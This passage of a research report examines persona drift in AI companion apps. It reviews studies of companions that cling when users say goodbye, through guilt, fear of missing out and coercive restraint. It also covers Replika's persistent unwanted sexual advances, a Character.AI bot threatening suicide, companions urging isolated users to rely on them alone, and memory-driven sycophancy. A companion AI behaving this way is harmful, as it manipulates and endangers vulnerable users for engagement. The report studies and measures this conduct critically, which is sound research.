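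PersistBench reports the most alarming figure, a median failure rate of 97% on memory-induced sycophancy across 18 models. Its test cases came from a search for combinations of memories and questions that reliably made models fail, so the rate applies to hard cases, not ordinary use. OpenAI also observed that memory sometimes worsened ChatGPT's sycophancy, which is consistent with these experiments.

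This evidence concerns only agreement with the user, which is one part of a persona. It supports the step in the loop where stored text changes how a model replies in a new chat, but it doesn't establish that a companion's jealousy would persist after being condensed into a note. Similarly, *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of chatbots over 20-turn conversations, names memory as a likely contributor to the reinforcement of delusions but could not test it.

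### Four weeks with the same chatbot

*When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026), a longer study, found a change away from clinginess. Chu, Wu and colleagues analysed about 47,000 turns of conversation with GPT-4.1, Replika and Character.AI. They sorted user messages into five states, such as internal distress or asking for help, and chatbot replies into seven types, such as advice, emotional validation or follow-up questions. They then estimated π(a | s), the probability that a chatbot gives a reply of type a to a user in state s.

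Only GPT-4.1 had data over time. Its conversations came from *How AI Companionship Develops* (Hwang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a study in which 110people chatted with it weekly for four weeks. The model had a minimal system prompt and a memory that lasted between sessions.

When users expressed internal distress, the probability that GPT-4.1 would set a boundary, push back or refer them to outside help rose by about 4 percentage points a week. Boundary-setting accounted for 55% of this increase, referral for 37%, and pushback for 8%. Over the same period, the probability of a follow-up question fell by about 8 points a week. The mix of user states stayed stable, so a rise in distress doesn't explain the change.

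This is reassuring for anyone who fears that memory makes companions possessive, since a possessive companion wouldn't send its user to a therapist. Chu and colleagues, however, see the change as gradual disengagement because they regard follow-up questions as important support. Either way, the chatbot's manner shifted over a month in a direction apparently not specified in its minimal instructions, which would make the shift a form of persona drift.

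The study had no comparison group without memory, so memory may not have been responsible. Averages can also hide differences between users. In an exploratory comparison, people with a strong bond to their own AI companions got more warmth and less advice from GPT-4.1 when they asked for help. GPT-4.1 is a general-purpose assistant, and the donated Replika and Character.AI chats didn't track users over four weeks, so how those companions change over a month remains unknown.

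The participants' impressions moved in the opposite direction from GPT-4.1's behaviour. Hwang and colleagues found that by the third week, people saw the generic chatbot much as they saw their own companions. A user's sense that a companion has grown closer is therefore poor evidence that its persona has changed. The Future of Privacy Forum argues in *"Personality vs. Personalization" in AI Systems* that remembered details can themselves give people the false impression that a system understands and cares for them.

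### From drifted chats to the next version

Drift within conversations could reach the model's weights if the developer trains on the logs. The student's three sessions would enter the engagement log. If the training rule rewards replies that keep users chatting, "Do they understand you the way I do?" would count as a success because she stayed for another ten minutes. Drift within chats could therefore be the source of the clingy replies assumed in the earlier compounding calculation.

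Long conversations could have an outsized influence. Suppose that 2% of chats drift and that these contain ten times as many replies as the others. If the developer samples replies at random, drifted chats supply

(0.02 × 10) / (0.02 × 10 + 0.98 × 1) ≈ 17%

of the training data. Sampling one reply per chat would bring that back to 2%.

Drift could get worse if the training logs omit the companion's stored memories, just as it could if role-play logs omit character descriptions. Without those memories, the companion's reproachful greeting in session three looks like a normal way to open a chat about photosynthesis.

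Drift that occurs during conversations may not carry over into a model fine-tuned on their logs. Users may abandon a companion that has drifted, filters may remove its worst output, and annotators may prefer better replies.

No published study appears to have measured whether training on chats in which the persona drifted changes the next version of a companion. Lu and colleagues leave the effect of training data on a model's position in persona space to future work. A company with logs could test this by ranking conversations by how far they drifted from the specified character. It could then train one copy of the model on all the conversations and another on all but the most drifted tenth, and compare how the two copies greet a new user when no memories are stored.

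## What have companion apps done unprompted, and can training on logs explain it?

Companion apps have tried to guilt users into staying, made sexual advances to people who wanted a friend and, in one reported case, threatened suicide. Training on engagement logs could explain some of this, but in almost every documented case another cause fits at least as well. The behaviour most likely to have come from such training is Replika's sexual behaviour in the early 2020s, because its maker said at the time that it had fine-tuned the model on user feedback.

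### How six apps replied to a goodbye

The most systematic test is in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* by De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), who first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. On Flourish, a wellness companion, 11.5% of 20,810 conversations included a farewell such as "gtg" or "ttyl", and users who had sent more messages were more likely to write one.

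The team then tested six companion apps, with GPT-4o writing the user's messages. After four exchanges, the simulated user sent a stock farewell, such as "I think I'll log off now", and the researchers recorded the reply. They collected 200 replies from each app and sorted the manipulative ones into six tactics:

- **Premature exit** suggests that the user is leaving too soon ("You're leaving already?").
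- **Fear of missing out** offers a reason to stay, such as a selfie the user hasn't seen.
- **Emotional neglect** implies that leaving will hurt the companion ("Please don't leave, I need you!").
- **Emotional pressure to respond** demands an answer before the user goes.
- **Ignoring the user's intent to exit** means carrying on as if there had been no goodbye.
- **Physical or coercive restraint** suggests that the user can't leave without permission ("No, you're not going").

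| App | Manipulative replies | Character tested |
|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% | Popular characters, picked at random |
| Talkie | 57.0% | Popular characters, picked at random |
| Replika | 31.0% | A new profile for each chat |
| Character.AI | 26.5% | Popular characters, picked at random |
| Chai | 13.5% | Not specified |
| Flourish | 0% | The app's own companion |

The five apps other than Flourish used these tactics in 37% of their 1,000 replies to scripted farewells. The abstract incorrectly describes this as 37% of 1,200 "real farewells". Restraint, the most coercive tactic, appeared in about 5% of the 1,000 replies.

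Every chat in the study was new and only four exchanges long, so neither a long conversation nor a stored memory could have caused the clinging. The simulated user made friendly small talk, so it is unlikely to have steered the app into clinging.

The character descriptions are harder to rule out as a cause. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers chatted with whichever popular characters appeared, and jealous boyfriends are popular on such platforms. Some of the characters that refused to let the user go may have been written to be possessive. The high rates on PolyBuzz and Talkie could therefore reflect their users' taste in characters more than the apps' training.

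Replika's 31% is more informative because a new Replika profile doesn't use a character that another user wrote. The main possible causes are therefore the model's weights and Replika's own instructions, and the audit can't distinguish between their effects.

Chai has published the clearest account of training on whether users keep chatting, yet it had the lowest rate of clingy replies among the five commercial apps that produced any. If that kind of training were the main cause, Chai's rate would probably have been among the highest. But Chai's methods have changed since 2023, and the characters behind its replies may have been milder than those on PolyBuzz.

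Flourish accepted the goodbye in all 200 tries, so its true failure rate is probably below 1.5%. This shows that a companion app can accept a goodbye almost every time. De Freitas and colleagues attribute the result to Flourish's purpose, since its maker is a public benefit corporation focused on wellbeing. But Flourish also differs from the other apps in its character and instructions, and probably in its model, so the comparison doesn't show which difference explains the result.

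### Do people stay when a companion clings?

Training on logs can teach a model to cling only if clinging replies get better labels than kind goodbyes. In the main experiment De Freitas and colleagues ran to test this, 1,161 adults chatted for 15 minutes with a GPT-4 companion called Jessie, then sent a farewell. Jessie replied with either a friendly goodbye or one of five manipulative lines taken from the audit, and participants could leave at once or chat for up to ten more minutes.

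In a later experiment, 1,137 other people read a short exchange that ended with either one of the same manipulative lines or a neutral goodbye, then rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app. The table combines these results with the audit's.

| Reply to the farewell | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Time stayed | Messages sent | Intention to quit (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
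| Ordinary goodbye | – | 16 s | 0.23 | 46 |
| Premature exit | 34% | 43 s | 0.98 | 48 |
| Emotional neglect | 21% | 42 s | 0.93 | 70 |
| Pressure to respond | 20% | 55 s | 1.46 | 60 |
| Fear of missing out | 16% | 98 s | 3.60 | 43 |
| Restraint | 13% | 63 s | 1.59 | 74 |

Every tactic kept people longer than an ordinary goodbye did. According to the abstract, the tactics increased engagement by up to 14 times, while the averages in the table give about 16 times for messages and 6 times for time spent.

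People kept replying for reasons other than enjoyment. The researchers read 250 conversations in which participants had replied to a manipulative line, 50 for each tactic. In about three-quarters of them, the participant repeated that they were leaving. Many replied out of politeness, and some were annoyed. One wrote, "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol". Only the fear-of-missing-out line, in which Jessie said it wanted to say one more thing, made nearly everyone curious.

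This is good evidence for the first link in the causal chain, that users reward certain replies. A training rule that counts any further message as success would favour all five tactics. However, the participants were paid and had known Jessie for 15 minutes. A third experiment found that the fear-of-missing-out line worked equally well after 5 minutes and after 15, but neither is much like a year-long relationship.

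A company that rewarded return visits might get a different result. People who read the restraint and neglect lines said they were much more likely to quit the app, while the fear-of-missing-out line had no clear effect on whether they intended to quit. Training on retention should therefore discourage guilt and threats, at least if people do what they say they will. A companion trained on either signal could still learn to hint at secrets.

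The audit's results don't fit that prediction well. The tactic that worked best in the experiment made up only 16% of the manipulative replies, while the most common one, "You're leaving already?", was among the weakest. This is only weak evidence against engagement training as the main cause, because training can only amplify replies that a model already writes, and a mild complaint about someone leaving is presumably common in ordinary dialogue.

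### What Replika started and what it went along with

The largest collection of harmful companion chats comes from Reddit. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of AI Companionship*, gathered 35,390 excerpts that 10,149 Replika users posted between 2017 and 2023, mostly as screenshots. Two researchers labelled 2,000 of them and GPT-4o labelled the rest. They found harmful behaviour in 29% of the excerpts.

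People share the conversations that shock or amuse them, so the 29% isn't the rate at which Replika misbehaved. It may also be too high for the excerpts, since the human coders found harm in 454 of the 2,000 they coded, or 23%.

Three of the thirteen categories come closest to a coercive persona:

- **Sexual misconduct** made up 16.3% of the harmful cases. It included advances that continued after the user had objected.
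- **Control** made up 6.2%. One user asked whether to leave work early, and Replika said yes, "because you want to spend more time with me!!"
- **Manipulation** made up 3.5%. It covered guilt and jealousy, but also attempts to sell virtual outfits.

Together these make up about 2,700 excerpts, or 8% of everything the team collected. Disregard was twice as common as control. When one user said that their daughter had been bullied, Replika remarked that it was Monday. That looks more like a weak model failing to follow the conversation than a change of persona.

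Zhang and colleagues also classified Replika's role by who began the harm. When Replika began it, they called the chatbot a perpetrator if it did the harm itself, for instance by insulting the user, and an instigator if it encouraged the user to do something harmful. When the user began it, they called Replika a facilitator if it joined in and an enabler if it approved or failed to object.

Harmful replies that follow the user's lead and those that come unprompted suggest different causes. When a user says he is smoking a joint and Replika plays along, the user has steered the conversation, and a model trained to be agreeable will tend to follow. Training on user approval could well make this worse. But neither the user's steering nor the model's agreeableness explains why Replika would tell a user, unprompted, that he is a failure.

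The paper doesn't report how many cases fall into each role, so it can't show how much of the harm was unprompted. Users clearly caused some of it on purpose. In one popular challenge, they gave Replika a virtual gun or knife to see what it would do. A screenshot also shows only the part of a conversation the user chose to post, so an advance that looks unprompted may have followed an hour of flirting.

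Some users thought that "toxic users" had trained "toxicbots". Zhang and colleagues report this as speculation, and it can't be tested with their data. Replika changed models several times over the six years, so the excerpts don't describe a single system.

### Did user feedback make Replika sexually aggressive?

Another study gives that speculation some support. Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi (2025), in *AI-induced Sexual Harassment*, searched 154,315 Google Play reviews of Replika, posted from September 2017 to October 2023, for complaints about sexual harassment. They filtered the reviews by length and sentiment, had GPT-3.5 pick out likely cases, and checked those by hand, leaving 800 reviews.

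In 177 of these reviews, the chatbot persisted after the user had objected. In 79, the behaviour started very early, sometimes within minutes. Another 85 described safety measures that didn't work. One user had chosen the "brother" setting so that Replika wouldn't flirt, but it flirted anyway. Another complained that downvoting its advances made no difference.

The early cases can't be the result of a long conversation, and the user had little time to steer the companion. In the "brother" case, the user had asked for the opposite of what they got. By this report's definition, that response is persona drift if Replika's developers hadn't asked for it either.

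Namvarpour and colleagues set the complaints against a timeline of changes to the app:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| March 2020 | Replika generates replies with GPT-2 |
| June 2020 | It gains early access to GPT-3 |
| About January 2021 | It stops using GPT-3 |
| By August 2021 | It uses its own version of GPT-2, fine-tuned on user feedback |
| September 2022 | Avatars can send selfies, including erotic ones from female avatars |
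| December 2022 | Male avatars can send erotic selfies too |
| Early 2023 | Italy's data protection authority acts, and Replika restricts sexual features |

Complaints rose after the move to generative models, surged when the company introduced selfies and peaked at 2.97% of the month's reviews in December 2022. (One passage in the paper gives December 2023, but the data end two months before that.) Complaints fell sharply once the company restricted erotic role-play.

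The August 2021 entry comes from a Reddit post by Eugenia Kuyda, the company's chief executive, and is the closest thing here to direct evidence. The company trained a model on user feedback, and complaints about unwanted sexual behaviour later increased. Namvarpour and colleagues suggest that the switch to this less constrained model may have contributed.

Erotic role-play was one of Replika's most popular features, so many users presumably upvoted flirtation. If the training examples left out each user's relationship setting, the model would have learned to flirt with everyone, including people who had chosen "brother" as the setting. One user's downvotes would then have little effect against thousands of upvotes from others.

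But this is a hypothesis, because nobody outside the company knows what the examples contained or which feedback it used. The switch also replaced GPT-3 with a model derived from the older GPT-2, so the base model and the training data changed together. The largest surge came more than a year after the switch and coincided with the selfies. The fall in early 2023 is weak evidence about the cause, since restricting sexual messages removes them whatever caused them.

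Some of the behaviour may have come from a sales feature rather than a language model's persona. In 93 reviews, users described advances that led to a request for payment. Seven messages into one user's first conversation, the companion said it had "missed" them and offered to show them blurred lingerie pictures. If this was a sales feature, it would have behaved the same way with any model.

*Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) describes another problem with Replika, besides the erotic selfies. In tests with simulated vulnerable users, the app sometimes told them that they didn't need anyone else.

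### Sixteen young adults and their companions

Reviews and screenshots contain little about how a relationship developed. Chen and Hiniker interviewed 16 people who had been in romantic relationships with AI companions, and 13 of them also shared parts of their chats. The companions ran on more than a dozen services, including Character.AI, Replika, Kindroid, ChatGPT and the Chinese app Maoxiang.

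The companion that threatened suicide was a Character.AI bot that another user had based on a book character with a mental illness. The woman who dated it hadn't read the book, and at first it seemed to be a gentleman. Later it called her an idiot and told her not to wear a dress to a party. When she wanted to break up, it said it would kill itself if she left.

The source material explains this better than engagement training does. A model asked to play a disturbed character from a novel will draw on the novel, if it was in the pretraining data, and on many other stories in which such men threaten suicide. The creator may have considered this good role-play. But the user hadn't agreed to it, and she said it left her afraid to try another AI relationship.

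Training could still have made the threat more likely. If earlier users had stayed to argue with characters who threatened them, and the company had rewarded the model for keeping them in the conversation, the model might produce threats more readily. To find out, someone would have to give the same description to a version of the model that wasn't trained on the logs.

Other cases suggest other causes:

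- **A general assistant.** One man told his ChatGPT companion that he was tired of studying. It replied that it wondered whether he would stop talking to it when his life improved. He asked what had made it worry, so a training rule based on continuation would have counted the reply as a success. His own instructions or the chat's history could equally have produced it.
- **Phone notifications.** A woman visiting her boyfriend received messages from her Character.AI companion asking why she was with a person "and not me right now". The model may have written the words, but the app decided to send them.
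- **A paywall.** A companion on the app BIMOBIMO would angrily block its user during arguments. She used up her free messages trying to win it back, then had to pay for more.
- **Sexual persistence.** A Maoxiang companion turned every subject to sex. When its user objected, it said that sexuality was part of its nature, and it didn't change.

Chen and Hiniker conclude that companions "are designed to hold onto users tightly". They documented what the companions wrote but didn't examine any company's prompts, training data or plans, so their evidence doesn't establish that the behavior was designed. The study was also small, and the participants chose which chats to share. Some had already posted publicly about their relationships.

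Clinging appeared in companions from different companies that presumably don't share user logs, so one firm's logs can't explain it. Either several firms trained on similar signals, or the tendency comes from something their models have in common, such as pretraining on the same romance fiction.

### Two contrasts: Sydney and Ani

A chatbot can become possessive without any training on companion logs. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, code-named Sydney, told a *New York Times* reporter that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. Microsoft had opened the chatbot to the public only about a week earlier, leaving little time to retrain it on those users' chats.

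Microsoft said that sessions of 15 or more questions could pull the model away from its intended tone, and it soon limited each chat to five turns. The reporter had talked to Sydney for about two hours and pressed it to discuss its hidden desires, so his questions probably contributed too. Length doesn't fully explain the behavior, because some users got hostile replies in shorter chats.

In July 2025, xAI added Ani, a flirtatious anime character, to its Grok app. Knox and colleagues mention that Ani pushed sexually explicit role-play in an app reportedly rated as suitable for 12-year-olds. Ani was also possessive, but according to versions of its instructions that circulated online, xAI had told the model to play a codependent and extremely jealous girlfriend. If those instructions are genuine, Ani's jealousy isn't persona drift, since the developer asked for it.

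Transcripts from Sydney, Ani and a companion that had learned to be clingy from engagement logs could look much alike. We can only tell what caused the behaviour by seeing whether it changes when a possible cause changes.

### Which evidence would tell the causes apart?

Knox and colleagues suggest that harmful traits may also come from "designing for believability", which means designing a companion so that users feel it has emotions and desires. Such a companion can seem hurt when its user leaves, even if nobody rewarded it for keeping people online.

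The table below sets out the main rival causes of the behaviour in these studies.

| Possible cause | Evidence that would point to it | Case it fits best |
|---|---|---|
| Training on logs | With the same base model, prompt and characters, clinging increases after training on the logs, and doesn't when the developer removes the engagement reward or the clingy examples | Replika's sexual advances from 2021, possibly |
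| The developer's system prompt | Clinging stops when the developer changes the prompt and leaves the weights alone | Ani |
| The character description | The same model clings as some characters and not as others | The suicide threat, and perhaps many replies on PolyBuzz and Talkie |
| Fiction in pretraining | The model already writes such lines before any training on chats | Jealous partners across many unrelated services |
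| The user's own steering | Clinging disappears when a neutral user starts a new chat | Replika with a virtual gun |
| A long conversation or memory | Clinging starts late, and stops when the user opens a new chat or clears the memory | Sydney |
| App features | The same message or payment request appears whichever model is running | Replika's blurred pictures |

These causes can also work together. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model tries to keep the user from leaving in 5% of goodbyes when it plays an easygoing character and 40% when it plays a jealous one. After the developer trains it on engagement logs, the rates rise to 10% and 60%. Training added 5 percentage points for the easygoing character and 20 for the jealous one, so the jealous description makes the effect of the logs larger.

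An outsider who tests only the jealous character in the new version will measure 60%. Most of that comes from the character's description, since 35 of those points separate the two characters even before the training, and part of it comes from the logs. Working out the shares requires testing both characters in both versions, and the company has probably withdrawn the old one.

### What the Character.AI cases have established

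Lawsuits can force a company to reveal how it built its models, so the cases against Character.AI looked like a chance to settle the question. The best known concerns Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida who died by suicide in 2024 after a romantic and sexual relationship with one of the site's characters, which was based on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*.

His mother, Megan Garcia, sued that October. Her complaint treated the app as a defective product. It alleged that the company had made its characters seem human and had let them have sexual conversations with a child. It also alleged that the company had trained its models on toxic and sexually explicit material and had exploited children's data to improve them.

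In May 2025, a federal judge let most of the claims go ahead. At that stage a court assumes that the alleged facts are true, so the ruling didn't decide whether training had caused anything. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that in early 2026 Character.AI settled several suits that accused it of pushing teenagers towards self-harm and suicide. Those cases ended without a trial, so there was no public finding on how the models came to behave as they did.

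In 2025 the company stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters, according to Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*. The change was a response to the risk to teenagers, and we can't tell from it whether that risk came from the training, the characters or the absence of safeguards.

The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reports that state and international investigations and private lawsuits are continuing. One of them could still reveal training records, but the company has little future left in its present form.

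### Who will own the models and the chats?

Character.AI's parent company filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on October 12, 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). The company put its models, training datasets and users' private conversations up for sale or licence.

The auction had two winners. The company's announcement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), says that Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC will buy the app, the brand and the AI models for more than $32 million in cash and other consideration. The News International reports that the cash part is $24.7 million. Disney will pay $20 million for a permanent, non-exclusive licence to some of the technology, along with certain legal claims.

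Smirks and Pangs had existed for less than three weeks. Harrison Dupré reports that the company at first tried to keep its backer secret, but the judge would let it open the bidding only if it named the backer, which was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

Neither sale is final. The court has scheduled a hearing for December 7 and 8, and the company hopes to close both deals around December 31.

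In October, state attorneys general told the court that it must address privacy and the protection of minors before any sale of data, according to Law360's *AGs Say Character.AI Chats Must Be Protected In Ch. 11 Sale*. That month, 39 states and the District of Columbia set nine conditions for anyone who acquired the platform and its users' data. *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026) found that the standard contract the company filed for bidders on November 5 included none of them. Any such protection would have to come from elsewhere, such as the court's order approving the sale.

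After a hearing on October 30, the judge indicated that he would overrule the states' objections to the bidding rules, and he approved the rules on November 4. The coalition has since grown to 41 states and the District of Columbia. It says the data include chats from more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of which belong to minors.

The company has partly addressed this concern. It announced that it will not transfer the accounts of users under 18, or their associated data, to Smirks and Pangs. Adults' chat histories will move with the platform so that people can keep using their characters. The company denies that it is selling to a data buyer.

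Leaving minors' accounts out of the sale doesn't remove what the models may have learned from them. If Character.AI trained on teenagers' romantic chats, the buyer will get the effects in the models' weights. *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (Jones, 2026) argues that the court should pause the sale until it can establish how the company built the models. The attorneys general also raised this question in a filing on November 20.

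### Why outsiders can't settle the cause

Jones is mainly worried about whether the company had a legal right to the data, but a proper answer would also help explain the characters' behaviour. Outside researchers can see what a character writes and, sometimes, a public description of it. They usually can't see the system prompt, the full character definition, the stored memories or the training examples.

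Watching an app over time doesn't show what caused users' complaints. Replika, for example, changed its base model, training data, pictures and rules on sexual content within about three years, and each change could have affected the complaints. Companies also have no obvious reason to publish a test that might show their training made a companion coercive, particularly while they face lawsuits.

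A company could test this fairly easily by comparing the model before and after a round of training on logs, using the same prompts, characters and users trying to say goodnight. It could then train a third copy on the same chats without the engagement reward. If only the copy trained with the reward put more pressure on users to stay than the original did, the reward would be the cause. If both copies did, the chats alone would be enough to cause the change.

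If the court approves the sale, Smirks and Pangs will have Character.AI's current models and its adult users' chats. It could run the comparison only if someone kept the older models and a record of how Character.AI trained them.

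## How can persona drift be detected?

Detecting persona drift requires comparing a companion with an earlier version, its specified character, or its own behavior earlier in the conversation. Most published tests score one version once, so they can show that a companion behaves badly but not that it has changed, unless someone repeats them under the same conditions.

### Testing Replika with vulnerable simulated users

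In *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (May 2026), Juneja and Lomidze tested Replika with nine simulated users. Eight were a man and a woman for each of four conditions: depression, generalised anxiety, post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) and eating disorders. The ninth was a man from the incel community, an online subculture of men who resent women for rejecting them. A clinical psychologist chose among draft descriptions of the users, and Gemini 2.5 Flash played them. As a check, the simulated users filled in standard questionnaires, such as the Beck Depression Inventory, and scored in the severe or clinical range.

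The simulated users chatted with Replika in boyfriend or girlfriend mode. Each began with 40 getting-to-know-you exchanges, because companions can behave differently on a new account, and then went through nine scenarios of up to 15 turns. Four scenarios concerned the user's own condition. The other five, which included infidelity and sharing bank details, were the same for everyone. A separate check, also run on Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored how well each message suited the character, and about a quarter were sent back for rewriting. GPT-5 then labelled Replika's 1,674 replies by type and as harmful or harmless.

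The paper reports that 15.2% of replies were harmful, although its breakdown by condition adds up to 14.2%.

| Simulated user | Harmful replies | Worst scenario specific to the condition |
|---|---|---|
| Eating disorder | 26.6% | Compensating for eating, and social judgement (62.5% each) |
| PTSD | 14.5% | Substance use (56.2%) |
| Depression | 11.6% | Withdrawing from people (46.9%) |
| Incel | 7.5% | Violent fantasy (31.2%) |
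| Anxiety | 7.3% | None (0% in all four) |

Of the 237 harmful replies in the breakdown, 235 supported or mirrored the user, as did 91% of all Replika's replies. Replika set a boundary in only 1.4% of its replies. When a user announced a plan to do something risky, 65.8% of replies were harmful. For example, Replika promised its support "no matter what" to a user with an eating disorder who planned a day without food.

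Replika gave no harmful replies in the scenario about active suicidal thoughts, so a tester who checked only for the most obvious danger would have passed it.

Some replies came closer to a coercive persona. When the users with depression withdrew from other people, Replika often encouraged them to rely on it alone. It also asked a user who was unhappy in a relationship, "What if choosing me could lead to something better?" But the test measured all kinds of harm, and anger appeared in fewer than 1% of replies.

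Juneja and Lomidze repeated the test on Character.AI with two plain characters, "Boyfriend" and "Arranged Girlfriend", and found harm in 35.7% of 1,586 replies. The choice of characters matters because a villain would have raised the rate without any drift.

These percentages don't estimate harm in ordinary use, since every simulated user was vulnerable or hostile and the scenarios made harmful replies more likely. They also don't show whether Replika had become worse, which would require testing an earlier or later version with the same simulated users.

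### Measuring companionship one message at a time

*INTIMA* (Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite, 2025) presents a test that needs far fewer resources. Its 368 messages are based on 31 behaviours that people described in Reddit posts about AI companionship, such as naming the chatbot or preferring it to people. The tested model answers each message once. A judge model then rates how strongly the reply reinforces companionship, for example by claiming feelings or prolonging the chat, and how strongly it maintains boundaries, for example by pointing the user to other people.

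All four models that Kaffee and colleagues tested reinforced companionship more than they maintained boundaries. Gemma 3 did so most and Phi-4 least, with o3-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 in between. The researchers warn that boundaries weaken as users become more vulnerable. Their results for Claude fit that warning better than their results for o3-mini, which maintained more boundaries with vulnerable users than Claude did.

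In the bachelor's thesis *Evaluating Persona-Aware Boundary-Setting and Companionship-Reinforcing Behaviour in LLM Companions*, van der Velden (2026) gave Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.4-mini INTIMA messages along with seven different user profiles. The models made more attempts to keep vulnerable users talking, but did not set firmer boundaries with them.

A high companionship score on the INTIMA benchmark isn't evidence of drift, because companion models are designed to behave this way. A girlfriend character who says she missed the user is doing what he asked for. The isolation score is more useful because it tracks replies that present the AI as better than other people. If that score rises between two versions playing the same easygoing character, the persona has probably drifted. But INTIMA scores single replies, so it can't measure how a companion behaves after the user has confided in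 it for an hour, or whether it lets the user leave.

### Tests over many turns

For longer conversations, testers must decide whether the simulated user should react to the companion. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) describes the simplest design, a fixed script. Researchers sent the same 30 messages, one for each day of a user's slide into psychosis, to fifteen models from several generations. Any difference in the replies must come from the models or from chance. However, a companion that begs the user to stay receives the same next message as one that says goodnight, so the script can't show how the companion's behaviour would affect the rest of the conversation.

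*CompanionBench* (Liu, Chai and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a simulated user trained on real conversations. Over 20 turns, this user reveals more only if the companion earns it, and withdraws when the companion lectures, judges or rushes. Among the 28 companion agents tested, the most common failure was offering warmth in place of real support. Agents built for role-play ranked near the bottom. A company that measured only how warm and immersive its characters were could therefore miss a decline in how well they treated people.

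When the user reacts, though, two versions of a companion may end up in quite different conversations. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland et al., 2026) offers a compromise. Its simulated user words each message freely but has a set aim at certain turns, such as mentioning a deadline at turn three. In repeated runs, disagreement about which planned points were covered was 6.1% with these aims and 18.9% without them.

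ImpactBench is also the broadest recent test, covering ten models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, in 48,540 conversations of up to six turns. In conversations that tested for a harmful behaviour, the models avoided it 53.1% of the time, and 44.6% of the time when the harm was psychological. These figures include many behaviours beyond companionship, such as doing students' work for them, and the simulated users were trying to make the models fail.

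### How attachment grows in a conversation

*CoMPASS* (Singh, Keavney and colleagues, 2026) is closer to what a companion maker needs. In it, Claude Sonnet 4 plays four people who start with an ordinary request, such as help with homework, and become more attached over up to 12 turns. Depending on the conversation, the user treats the model being tested as human, expresses love, hands over decisions, or does all three. In the control conversations, the same four people never become attached. A judge scores each reply from 0 (maintains a boundary) to 3 (actively reinforces the attachment).

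Singh and colleagues ran a total of 800 conversations with eight models that were free to use in April 2026. Average scores were 0.14 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 0.26 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, about 0.4 for GPT-5 and GPT-5-nano, about 0.8 for two Gemini Flash models and Grok 4.1 Fast, and 0.99 for an older Grok model. Models from the same company scored similarly regardless of size, and the researchers think this points to differences in how the companies train them after pretraining.

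The control conversations make this a better test of drift than a score alone. If a companion's replies become more possessive with an attached user but not in the control, the conversation is changing it. If they become more possessive in both after an update, the update is more likely the cause. But in CoMPASS the user always pushes for closeness, so the scores mostly measure whether a model reciprocates. Only one of the judge's seven ratings, for emotional content the user didn't ask for, would detect clinginess that the companion initiates.

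Testing on real transcripts avoids the doubts about simulated users. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) uses 589 stretches of conversation from 18 people who had suffered delusions and psychological harm while using chatbots. It gives newer models each conversation up to one of the user's messages and scores the next reply. The share of replies with relationship behaviours, such as expressing romantic affinity, ranged from 7.1% for GPT-5.4-mini to 53.4% for Grok 4.20 without reasoning. When the team added 350 earlier messages, failures to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%, so a short test can make a model look safer than it is.

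DelusionEval's inputs are fixed, so researchers can also use it to compare model generations. GPT-4-turbo showed delusion-related behaviours in 32.3% of replies, GPT-4o in about half, and GPT-5.4 in 15.6%. However, another chatbot has already shaped each conversation before the tested model replies, so the test doesn't measure how the tested model would have influenced the user from the start, for better or worse.

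DelusionEval also shows that testing an update on a company's worst past chats can mislead. In the original transcripts, 86.2% of the replies showed delusion-related behaviours. GPT-4o had written most of them, but when Moore and colleagues ran it again on the same histories, its rate was only 50.3%. They expected this drop because they had selected the conversations for being harmful. A company that replays the chats behind its users' worst complaints will likewise see an improvement even if the new version behaves no differently. It should instead generate new replies from both versions and compare those.

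### Separating the latest message from the history

A companion may answer differently late in a conversation simply because the user is now talking about something painful. To rule this out, Kwok, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Small Talk*, gave models matched messages after different histories, such as one where the user had confided deeply from the start and one where the user had opened up gradually. The replies differed significantly in 119 of 832 comparisons (14.3%), most often in whether the model accepted the user's own account.

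Some of these effects lasted. When a user confided something painful and then returned to small talk, 30 of 38 differences were still detectable four turns later, though the typical difference had shrunk to 58% of its original size. In one case, a user who had mentioned panic attacks later said they needed to find the instructions for a project, and GPT-5.6 Sol advised them what to do if the search set off another attack.

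That reply could be thoughtful or intrusive, and Kwok and colleagues don't know how users would take it. Their method detects a change caused by the history, but someone still has to decide whether the change is unwanted. For a companion, that means checking the change against the character's description.

### Can the judges detect a small change?

Most of these tests use language models to judge the replies, and these models make mistakes. They agreed with people 86.8% of the time on safety labels in the Replika study, 83.3% on expert-reviewed cases in ImpactBench and 77.9% on the human-labelled data behind DelusionEval.

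Singh and colleagues scored every reply twice, once with Claude Sonnet 4 and once with GPT-5.2. The two judges ranked the eight models almost identically, but they disagreed in 10 of 24 comparisons about whether a particular kind of attachment had significantly raised a model's score. In 7 of those 10, they also disagreed about the direction of the change. The main reason was that Claude gave 52.4% of replies a 0, while GPT-5.2 gave a 0 to 8.9% and usually gave a 1.

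Testers should use the same judge for both versions of a companion. If a company upgrades its judge along with its companion, a more lenient judge could hide the drift.

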